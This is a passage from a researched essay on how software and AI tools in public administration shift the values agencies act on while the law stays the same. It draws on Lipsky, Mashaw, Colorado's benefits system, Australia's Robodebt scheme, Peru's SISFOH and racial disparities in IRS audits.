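# How AI tools change the values institutions act on while their rules stay the same

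## What are an institution's values in practice, and how does discretion carry them?

Public agencies apply written rules to large numbers of individual cases, such as who gets a benefit, whose tax return is audited and which family a social worker visits. The rules rarely settle every case, so officials also rely on judgment, habit and their managers' guidance. Over many cases, their choices add up to a set of priorities. Since the 1960s, agencies have used computers in this work, first to keep records, then to handle electronic forms, make automatic decisions and calculate risk scores, and most recently to read files and draft letters with AI. Any of these tools can change how officials decide cases without a change in the law. Researchers in public administration, law and computer science study how that happens and who is accountable for it.

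### Rules, discretion and operative values

In an invented case, a benefits agency overpaid a woman for eight months because her part-time earnings reached its records late, and she now owes the money. A regulation requires the agency to recover overpayments, but an official may waive a debt if recovery would cause hardship. The agency's formal rules are this regulation and the other laws and written policies that bind it.

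No figure defines "hardship". The official can lawfully waive the debt, refuse to waive it, or waive half. This room to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case is discretion, in the sense that matters here. (The word has a longer history: Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, went through its uses in law and other disciplines and found a concept with many facets.)

An agency's operative values are the priorities its decisions show in practice, regardless of what is written in its documents. Identifying them takes many decisions, because a single one reveals very little. Suppose officials usually waive the debts of parents with no savings and almost never waive those of childless people with no savings. The agency's decisions favour parents, even though the regulation contains nothing about children. The officials don't have to believe in the preference. An official may sympathise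 with everyone who writes in and still refuse most of them, because a waiver takes forty minutes of paperwork and a refusal takes one click. In practice, the agency is then putting the official's time ahead of the debtor's hardship, even if everyone who works there disagrees with that priority.

### How routines become policy

The classic account of this gap is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which describes the work of teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over their cases. Lipsky argued that these "street-level bureaucrats" make policy as well as carry it out.

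Lipsky argues that these officials are trained to respond to individuals but have too many clients and too little time, so they must deal with people in bulk. More rules do not solve the problem. He observed that the regulations in most American welfare departments were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so nobody could follow more than the basic ones. Police officers likewise could not arrest people for every offence they saw in a working day. Officials therefore develop shortcuts, which determine how citizens are treated. In Lipsky's words, the routines officials establish "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

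The official with the hardship clause might have sixty requests a week and no time to go through sixty household budgets. She settles on a rule of thumb, granting a waiver if a debt adviser has written in support and refusing otherwise. The formal rule is still about hardship, but her decisions now depend on the letter, which favours people who know how to find an adviser, even though no minister or manager chose to favour them.

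Lipsky's more general term for this is goal displacement, in which handling cases pushes aside the purpose of handling them. One of his examples comes from Martin Levin's study of criminal courts, where judges tended to treat getting through the caseload as an end in itself. Lipsky also pointed out that welfare offices under the same statutes were punitive in some cities and liberal in others. That is the most direct support for the idea that formal rules do not determine the values an institution acts on, though Lipsky gave no figures for it and warned that his account described central tendencies to which readers would know exceptions.

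He did not think reformers could simply remove discretion. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and a police officer cannot carry instructions for every hostile encounter. People want impartiality, but they also want compassion for special circumstances, which is why the hardship clause exists. And clients who believe that their well-being depends on a person are more likely to accept the system as legitimate.

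He also observed that good performance in street-level work is very hard to measure, because there is rarely any way to know what would have happened to a client had the official acted differently. A firm that serves its customers badly will eventually see the effect in its accounts, but an agency whose officials have gradually come to refuse most waivers may notice only a shorter queue.

### Three ideas of a just decision

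Lipsky located an agency's values in its routines but named few of them. The American law professor Jerry Mashaw named some in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the US disability benefits programme. Mashaw concluded that the programme's critics disagreed about what was wrong with it because they had three different ideas of what makes an administrative decision acceptable. Halliday and Scott set out these three models in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice* as follows.

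In the bureaucratic rationality model, legislators have already decided who deserves what, and the agency's job is to carry out their decision accurately, consistently and at low cost. An official's personal judgment therefore counts as a source of error. The professional treatment model is based on medicine. The official uses expertise to meet one client's needs within a relationship, and revises the judgment as circumstances change. The moral judgment model comes from the courts. What someone deserves or is responsible for is still undecided, so that person must have a full and equal chance to argue their case.

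All three approaches fit the woman with the debt and are lawful readings of the same clause. An agency focused on applying rules accurately would define hardship as, say, an income below a fixed sum after rent, check her records and give everyone in her position the same answer. A professional would ring her, learn that repayment would mean losing the car she drives to work, agree small instalments and review the case in six months. A fair hearing would let her see the calculation, answer any suggestion that she hid her earnings, and argue that the late records were not her fault.

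An agency cannot easily have all of this at once. Mashaw wrote that the internal logic of any one model "tends to drive the characteristics of the others from the field". In the example, once a fixed income limit decides the matter, there is nothing left to argue at a hearing, and the phone call becomes an unexplained departure from equal treatment.

Scholars have disputed whether Mashaw's three models are enough. Michael Adler added managerialism, consumerism and markets to cover later reforms of British public services. Halliday and Scott object that Mashaw drew his list from the critics of one programme at one moment, so there is no reason to think it complete. They also note that Robert Kagan's rival scheme includes negotiation, which Mashaw's omits. *Thinking about Administrative Justice*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, replies that Adler's additions mostly concern internal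 management and complaints, and that Mashaw's models are hard to improve on for front-line decisions. It concedes that they are weak on how agencies correct mistakes and learn from them. The reply seems right for following changes in front-line decisions, except that a manager's target for cases closed per week can push officials from one idea of justice to another, even though the target may not be an idea of justice itself.

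### Reading a trade-off from decisions

Mashaw's vocabulary names competing values without giving their weights. For one common type of decision, simple arithmetic gets at the weights.

Suppose the same agency must decide whether to stop a payment to someone who may no longer be eligible. Let *p* be the chance that the person is ineligible. Stopping does harm if the person was eligible after all, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × L_stop, where L_stop is the harm of a wrongful stop. Continuing to pay does harm if the person was ineligible, so its expected harm is *p* × L_pay, where L_pay is the harm of a wrongful payment. Stopping is the less harmful choice when *p* × L_pay is larger than (1 − *p*) × L_stop, which happens when *p* is above L_stop / (L_stop + L_pay). An official who stops payments whenever the chance of ineligibility exceeds some threshold *t* therefore acts as if

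**t = L_stop / (L_stop + L_pay)**

The ratio of the two harms, L_stop / L_pay, equals *t* / (1 − *t*). This ratio is the implied trade-off, which is how much more heavily one kind of error counts in the decisions than the other.

| Threshold *t* | Implied trade-off |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | A wrongful stop counts nine times as heavily as a wrongful payment |
| 0.6 | A wrongful stop counts one and a half times as heavily |
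| 0.5 | The two errors count equally |
| 0.2 | A wrongful payment counts four times as heavily as a wrongful stop |

Suppose a hundred people each have a 70% chance of being ineligible. If the agency stops payments only when that chance exceeds 90%, it keeps paying all of them, and about seventy get money they should not have. If the threshold is 50%, it stops paying all of them, and about thirty eligible people lose their income. The eligibility rules are the same in both cases. Waivers also depend on a threshold, because the official refuses one when the chance that the hardship is not genuine passes some level.

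The agency acts as if it had weighed L_stop against L_pay, but nobody there needs to have thought about either. The inference also depends on the official's estimates being roughly right. An official who believes the chance is 90% when it is really 60% means to be cautious but produces harsh results. A single value of L_stop hides that losing a payment hurts a family without savings far more than a family with them. Sometimes a threshold reflects staffing, as when an agency with investigators for only 500 cases pursues the 500 most suspicious. The people affected still live with the resulting trade-off, but reading it as the agency's moral preference would be over-interpreting it.

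### Value drift

Value drift is a gradual change in operative values that nobody with authority decided on, while the formal rules stay the same. It would include a case where the threshold for stopping payments fell from 0.9 to 0.6 over three years under the same regulation, without any minister, board or senior manager choosing the change. A wrongful stop would once have counted nine times as heavily as a wrongful payment, and would now count only one and a half times as heavily.

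Other things can produce similar statistics. A legislature may tell the agency to recover more debts, or a director may issue a written policy with a stricter test of hardship. That is authorised reform; people may dislike it, but they know whom to blame. A program may count one month's earnings twice and so create debts that nobody owes. That is plain error, and it breaks the agency's own standard, whereas drift moves the standard by which officials choose among lawful outcomes. (The boundary blurs when managers learn of an error and leave it in place because it saves money.)

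The mix of cases can also change. Suppose officials waive the debts of 80% of applicants in severe hardship and 20% of those in mild hardship. If the two groups are equal in size, the overall waiver rate is 50%. If only a fifth of applicants are in severe hardship the next year, the rate falls to 32%, even though officials treat each group as before. A falling waiver rate is therefore weak evidence of drift until someone compares similar cases.

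Drift can be for the better, for instance if officials gradually stop asking humiliating questions that the rules allow. It can also happen without computers, as when officials working with pen and paper developed the rule of thumb about advisers' letters. A claim that a tool caused a shift in values therefore has to be tested against what officials were doing, and would have gone on doing, without it.

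### From the counter to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the best-known history of how computers changed discretion, follows student grants and traffic fines at two Dutch agencies over several decades.

The officials who first handed out student grants had a great deal of discretion. They judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could also pay for an education.

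Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step of a procedure meant standardising the steps before it. A template for the decision letter required fixed categories of decision, which in turn required fixed items of information. By the early 1980s officials still had formal responsibility for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 laid down the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the old officers. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle cases through computer forms and templates that structure the decision.

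From about 1996 the agency began to automate further. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, the system drew on tax and municipal records, and a specialised official looked at a case only if the student complained or objected. In a system-level bureaucracy like this, software makes most individual decisions, and the people who design the software have the discretion.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, cameras and computers took over most of the enforcement, and drivers got a fixed fine whatever the circumstances.

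These cases test the definition of drift. The change in traffic fines was largely authorised reform, since the law changed. Student grants are harder to classify. Officials had become button-pressers before the 1986 Act confirmed it, but regulations had been tightening along the way, and politicians had approved both the amendments and the computers. According to Bovens and Zouridis, there was never an explicit debate about whether the transformation was desirable. This is a partial case of drift at most, because people with authority took many of the steps, though none of them considered the combined effect.

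Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Bovens and Zouridis later described how this had largely happened with Dutch student grants. The two accounts differ partly because they concern different work. Bovens and Zouridis limit theirs to large "decision-making factories" that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Laws with an if/then structure translate easily into code, unlike those that ask an official to weigh interests.

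A hardship clause belongs with the laws that call for officials to weigh circumstances, and Bovens and Zouridis recommend such clauses as a remedy for software that cannot take account of unusual cases. They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that decisions became more lawful when expert systems supported them fully, and that most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. An official who decides on waivers has this incomplete kind of support, because the software has already handled most of the case but the waiver is left to the official's discretion.

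### Five kinds of system

The Dutch programs applied rules that people had written. Many later systems learn their rules from data, which affects who can find out what values a system carries. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of system. The examples in the table come from that paper, and the last column applies each type to the invented debt case.

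| Type | What defines it | Example | In the debt case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the decision rules in code | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California | Refuses a waiver if savings exceed a fixed sum |
| Glass-box | The system learns rules from data, and experts can inspect them | Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 | Scores the chance of repayment from a few visible factors |
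| Black-box | The system learns rules for one task, and even experts cannot meaningfully inspect them | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants | Produces a similar score with no readable logic |
| General-purpose | A model with broad training, usually from an outside company, that users adapt to many tasks | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners | Summarises the woman's letter and drafts a reply |
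| Agentic | A system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings | Estonia's planned upgrade of its Bürokratt assistant | Gathers her records, prepares the decision and sends it |

The types overlap. General-purpose systems are a special case of black-box systems, and agentic systems are usually general-purpose models with added tools.

With hand-coded software, an auditor can in principle find the line where somebody decided what hardship means, but that line can still do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave even though it doesn't mention sex. In a glass-box model, the auditor can read the weights, but the weights come from past cases and can carry past inequalities forward. An auditor can test a black-box model only indirectly, such as by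 feeding it similar cases and comparing the results. General-purpose models add an outside supplier whose training data the agency cannot inspect, and their fluent explanations may not reflect how they produced the output. Agents may have no single moment of decision to review, so supervision has to happen while they run.

Researchers have often ignored these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 31% cited one type of system to motivate their work but studied another. A paper might open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a rule-based eligibility calculator. In 55% of the papers, the description lacked the detail needed to identify the system with certainty, and 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. Eleven papers studied general-purpose systems, and none studied agents.

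The percentages are rough. Flagging a paper for a single mismatched claim raises them, while letting the second reviewers remove flags but not add them lowers them. Choosing papers by citations also favours older work, which may partly explain the lack of discussion of agents. Even so, anyone asking in 2026 how language models and agents affect an agency's values has to reason largely from studies of written rules and risk scores. Some of those findings should apply to the newer systems. An official with sixty cases a week has much the same reason to accept a suggestion whether it is a number or a paragraph. There is no similar reason to expect findings about explaining a score by its weights to apply, because a system that produces paragraphs has no short list of weights to show.

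## What happens to a rule when it is turned into software?

An official can decide what hardship means when a request for a waiver arrives, but if waivers are automated, somebody has to decide before anyone applies. That person has to settle what hardship is, which records show it, what the program does when a record is missing, and which unusual circumstances are worth coding. Each of these choices can change who gets a waiver under the same regulation.

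### Four choices on the way to code

Two officials may read "hardship" differently, which is unfair, but a program applies one reading to everybody. The American law professor Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), gave several reasons why that reading can depart from the policy. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English and lose nuance. Programmers rarely know benefits law, and many governments save money by using the same designers for very different programmes. Officials' front-line habits may also end up in the code. For instance, the rule of thumb about advisers' letters could become a box that every applicant has to tick.

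The program also needs data. Agencies don't record hardship itself, but they do have bank balances, rents and declared earnings, so the programmer uses those instead. A balance of $900 looks the same whether the money is spare or is next week's rent. An official who rang the woman would learn about the car, but a program that checks her balance can't. People therefore do better if their troubles show up in official records.

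When a record is blank, the program can refuse the waiver, grant it or pass the case to an official. Suppose 100 applicants have no bank record and 40 of them are in real hardship. Refusing by default wrongs those 40, while granting by default writes off 60 debts that people could have repaid. Whoever sets the default makes that trade-off, probably without knowing either number. According to a class action that Citron cites, California's benefits system cancelled Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) for more than 5,000 people because they had not had an annual renewal. Neither federal nor state law required one for their group.

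Finally, exceptions take a lot of work to code. American law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, which referred to still others. Citron warned that a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Something similar happened in Florida in 2005, when the menu on the state's online application had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. The online form was the only way to apply, so caseworkers could not correct for the missing option. The state agreed to add it after relatives sued.

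The difficulty of coding a policy can also affect the formal rules. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be hard to automate. An agency that drops a policy this way changes its rules openly, but perhaps for a reason it would not state publicly.

### Wrong rules in Colorado

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which calculated eligibility for food stamps, Medicaid and other programmes. State programmers wrote the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. From the state's release notes, Citron counted more than 900 incorrect rules added to the tables between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law contained.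 Another turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system also gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but many of the errors still got through. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases, though some of these errors may have had causes other than the code. When workers did notice a wrong result, they sometimes entered fictitious data to get the right one. Officials eventually published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

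Most of this is error, which hurt some people and favoured others with no apparent purpose. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), also concluded that programmers had put wrong rules into benefit systems "more often by mistake or inattention". But the cancer rule stayed in place for about two years after a Denver newspaper reported it. An agency that leaves a known error alone for that long is in effect putting other work ahead of the patients, even if only because it has a long queue of repairs. Citron also pointed out that Colorado's failures were spectacular enough to attract lawsuits, and that a smaller distortion might never be discovered.

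The system's troubles continued. County workers might need 80 screens to process one moderately complex application, copying data by hand from one screen to another (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million over food stamp processing errors.

Colorado could at least correct a bad rule by finding the right line in a table. Some agencies are now trying systems without such a table. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and co-authors mention an agency that claimed its system had learned all of the state's eligibility rules on its own and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Such a system would still contain the four choices, but some would be in its training data and instructions, where nobody may have written them down as choices.

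### How Robodebt moved the burden of proof

Nobody in Colorado seems to have wanted the wrong rules, but officials in Australia had a warning about the central problem with the Robodebt scheme before it began. The scheme used hand-coded rules to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received income support. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the scheme's method was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991.

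Under that Act, a person's payment depends on what they earn each fortnight, so someone with no work for two weeks gets help for those two weeks. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single sum for the year.

For some years before 2015, the department had compared the two sets of figures and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. The commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), describes the procedure. Officers took about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information before the department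 could raise a debt. Officers sometimes spread a yearly income evenly over the fortnights, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate.

Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the steps that followed. The department proposed to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. It sent each person the employer's figure and asked them to go online and confirm or correct it. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system averaged the employer's figure over the period, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. Recipients now had to disprove debts that the department previously had to establish before demanding the money.

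That was hard to do, because the scheme went back about five years, while the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online and save staff time. Many letters went to old addresses, and pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

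Protection for vulnerable people also depended on a data field. Indicators on some files should have excluded those recipients from the scheme or brought them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that staff applied them inconsistently and that they often lapsed. Once an indicator lapsed, the person was treated as no longer vulnerable, much as people who did not reply were treated as owing money. The commission recommended ending the automatic expiry of these indicators, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

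Before Robodebt, the department demanded money only when an officer had good evidence of an overpayment. Under Robodebt, a mismatch and an unanswered letter were enough. Although the Act had not changed, the department was now willing to act on a much lower chance that the debt was real, and so gave less weight to the harm of a wrongful demand.

### Working through the averaging error

For example, a person might earn A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights, lose the job, and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Spreading the yearly total of A$20,800 over 26 fortnights gives A$800 for each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

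Say the benefit has a free area of A$100, meaning that the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings does not affect the payment, and a taper of 50%, meaning that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (These figures are illustrative.) On A$800 of earnings the reduction would be 0.5 × (A$800 − A$100) = A$350. The person correctly received the full payment for 13 fortnights, but averaging makes each payment look A$350 too high:

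**13 × A$350 = A$4,550**

All of this is false debt, and a 10% penalty would bring it to A$5,005. Suppose a second person earned A$800 every fortnight of the year while on benefit and reported these earnings. That person's tax file shows the same total.

| | Steady earner | Half-year worker |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings | A$20,800 | A$20,800 |
| Fortnights on benefit | 26 | 13 |
| Correct reduction per benefit fortnight | A$350 | A$0 |
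| Reduction after averaging | A$350 | A$350 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$4,550 |

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns a steady income all year but can be wrong for someone who works only half of it, because the yearly total doesn't show when the work was done. If the employer had given the correct dates of the job, the system could have spread the A$20,800 over 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, so a half-year job could be counted as a full-year one.

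People on income support are especially likely to have uneven earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. So averaging was least accurate for people who had used the benefit as the Act intended, to cover weeks without work.

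### The warnings and the end of the scheme

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the Act called for actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. A policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the department kept raising the need for legislation through January and February 2015. Ministers received a brief that February stating that the law would have to change, and on 20 February Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that the two departments should develop the idea on that basis.

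By 3 March the warning had disappeared. The proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely said that income would still be assessed in the same way. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The commission observed that the honest alternative was a bill to change the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier, and that such a bill would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

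The online system began full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. By Christmas, newspapers had run many stories about people issued with wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The department paused the online system in January 2017. It resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom a senior official had misled, concluded in April that the scheme was lawful.

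In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law, and in November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court also ruled the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts that settlement at A$1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

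The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of Social Services while the departments were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The investigators made these findings on the balance of probabilities. They did not refer either official to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

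### Counting the people and the money

Published figures for Robodebt vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The 866,857 discrepancies were possible overpayments that the department planned to examine, and many involved no debt. The figure of 99,404 people with debts based on averaged income covers the first months of the online system.

Across the whole scheme, the government demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). On average, it demanded around A$4,000 per person and took nearly A$2,000 from each person who paid. Close to A$1 billion remained uncollected.

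A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. That figure may include people who received letters or had debts only partly based on averaging, but the statement doesn't define "victims", so the narrower counts are safer to use.

### Did the software matter, or only the wish to save money?

Perhaps Robodebt has little to do with software, and the program simply carried out what ministers and officials wanted, which was savings. There is a lot of evidence for this view. The government had campaigned on reducing debt, and Morrison had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The 2015 package that included the scheme promised A$1.7 billion over five years. The commissioner's preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes public servants going to remarkable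 lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The unlawful step also didn't need automation. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff did the work by hand, and they too relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not answer.

The search for savings explains why officials chose averaging, why the legal warning dropped out of the proposal, and why the scheme survived its first summer of bad publicity, but it does not explain the scheme's scale. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to check 866,857 discrepancies. The projected savings depended on doing the work with almost no staff, so automation was part of the idea's appeal from the start. Automation also removed the officers who would have phoned people and learned that they had been out of work for half the year. Some faults came from the software alone. When employers'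 names failed to match, it counted the same earnings twice, and it sometimes deleted income that people had declared.

Colorado's wrong rules overpaid some people and refused others, as one would expect from careless translation. Robodebt's central error, by comparison, repeatedly produced debts, and people with authority had reasons to like that result. Careless translation alone can therefore move an agency away from its rules, but errors that consistently run in one direction suggest that someone benefits from them or at least has no reason to object. According to AAP, Robodebt was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

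Robodebt is only partly a case of value drift. Ministers openly chose to recover more money, so that part was authorised reform. The averaging was unlawful and some officials knew of the danger, so it was neither gradual nor a choice between lawful outcomes. But nobody with authority openly decided that welfare recipients should have to disprove debts from years earlier. Cabinet approved a proposal that hid the calculation, and the process itself shifted the burden of proof.

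### Who counts as poor in Peru

In Colorado and Australia, lawyers could compare the software with a statute and find the difference. Such a difference is harder to find when the policy is to help people in need and the software defines need in practice.

Peru uses a household targeting system called SISFOH to decide who gets many kinds of welfare. It sorts households into "not poor", "poor" and "very poor" based on salary, electricity consumption, and ownership of a vehicle or private health insurance (Gualdi and Ong, 2025, *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*). Gualdi and Ong call SISFOH an AI system, though these criteria look more like rules that people wrote than ones a model learned. Over the years, more ministries came to rely on its categories.

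When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, Peru's government created a one-off payment of 380 soles, about US$110, for households that had lost their income. To deliver it quickly, officials used SISFOH to prioritize urban households in the two poor categories. But a street trader or musician who had been getting by in February could be destitute in April and still count as "not poor", because SISFOH measured lasting poverty rather than sudden loss of income. The comptroller general found misallocations affecting nearly 10% of recipients, a figure that covers both payments to people who did not qualify and the exclusion of people in need.

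Gualdi and Ong call this drift, a political science term for what happens when policymakers leave a policy as it is while circumstances change its effects. It differs from value drift because the priorities in Peru did not change. The software kept applying them to a new situation, and officials were reluctant to alter it because so many programmes depended on it.

Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, draw a broader conclusion from the same system. They argue that standard categories redefined public value in narrow, measurable terms, that classifications came to seem legitimate because a computer had produced them, and that officials had less room to adapt. They call the result "algorithmic public value lock-in", meaning that a definition people chose for particular reasons becomes part of the infrastructure and is then hard for voters and politicians to revise.

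The narrowing is well supported, since the criteria did not account for recent job losses. The lock-in is less certain, because Gualdi and Ong's account of the pandemic rests on six interviews with former ministers and senior officials, who had some reason to blame the tool for the gaps in their own policy. The government also got around SISFOH by adding subsidies for groups that the first payment had missed, until coverage was almost universal. A former minister recalled that for one of these subsidies, officials paid everyone on the national identity register except those with a record of formal work, so households no longer needed a record showing that they were poor, as they had in the first round.

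## How does a risk score decide whom an agency pursues?

Officials in Peru wrote down what counted as poor, and the software applied their criteria. Many agencies also use models trained on past cases to score how much each new person or application deserves a closer look. The agency has to choose the target variable, which is what the model estimates, such as the chance that a tax return contains an error. It also has to set the threshold score for investigating.

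The law usually lets an agency choose whom to pursue first. A tax statute sets out what people owe and allows the authority to check their returns, but it rarely specifies whether the authority should start with the returns most likely to be wrong, the largest sums, or the money that is cheapest to collect.

### One set of taxpayers, three rankings

Suppose a tax authority can audit two groups of people, and that an audit always finds an error if there is one.

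| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 40% | 20% |
| Average size of an error | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of an audit | $50 | $500 |
| Expected recovery per audit | $400 | $2,000 |
| Recovery per dollar spent | $8 | $4 |

Suppose cases in group A have a 40% chance of a $1,000 error and cases in group B have a 20% chance of a $10,000 error. If a model ranks cases by the chance of an error, auditors pursue group A. If it ranks them by expected dollars, auditors pursue group B, because the expected error is $2,000 there and $400 in group A. If it ranks them by dollars recovered per dollar spent, auditors pursue group A again, because those audits cost less than a fifth as much. All three models are lawful and could be perfectly accurate.

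The choice also affects people who have done nothing wrong. With $50,000 to spend, the authority can audit 1,000 people in group A and recover $400,000, but 600 of those people filed correct returns. The same budget pays for audits of 100 people in group B, which recover $200,000, and 80 of those people filed correct returns. Recovering $200,000 from group A would mean auditing 300 people who filed correct returns. But a person audited in group B is more likely to have filed a correct return (80% against 60%). An authority that wants to spare honest taxpayers therefore has to decide whether it wants to audit fewer of them overall or make them a smaller share of the people it audits.

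The threshold then determines how far down the list the auditors go. Suppose the 1,000 people with the highest scores each have a 60% chance of an error, the next 1,000 a 40% chance, and the next 1,000 a 20% chance. If the authority audits all 3,000, it finds 1,200 errors, a success rate of 40%. But the last 1,000 audits find only 200 errors, and the other 800 are of people whose returns are correct. By auditing this last group, the authority acts as if missing an error were at least four times as bad as auditing someone needlessly. A manager is likely to see the overall success rate, which doesn't show this trade-off.

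The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has also had to choose between ranking taxpayers by the chance of an error and ranking them by its size. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS has historically selected audits using a model that classifies taxpayers by whether they are likely to have misreported, which is closer to ranking by the chance of an error.

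### The racial gap in American tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of how a target variable affects people. The study examused about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 IRS audits that followed. Much of it concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes and pays them cash if the credit exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns through the Dependent Database, which combines hand-written rules with risk scores and picks returns without human review.

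The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They based it on how common the taxpayer's first name, surname and home neighbourhood were among Black people and among everyone else. This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each group, which is not strictly true. To check the estimates, Treasury economists matched taxpayers to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records in which people had stated their own race. The probabilities followed those answers reasonably closely.

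The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Let *b* be the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited that taxpayer and 0 if it did not. The first method counts someone with a *b* of 0.7 as seven-tenths of a Black taxpayer and three-tenths of a non-Black one:

**Audit rate of Black taxpayers = sum of (*b* × *Y*) / sum of *b***

The rate for everyone else uses 1 − *b* in place of *b*. This method mixes the two groups, so it understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same *b*. The second method fits a straight line to audits against *b* and takes its slope as the gap. It overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are linked to audits for reasons other than race, such as poverty. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

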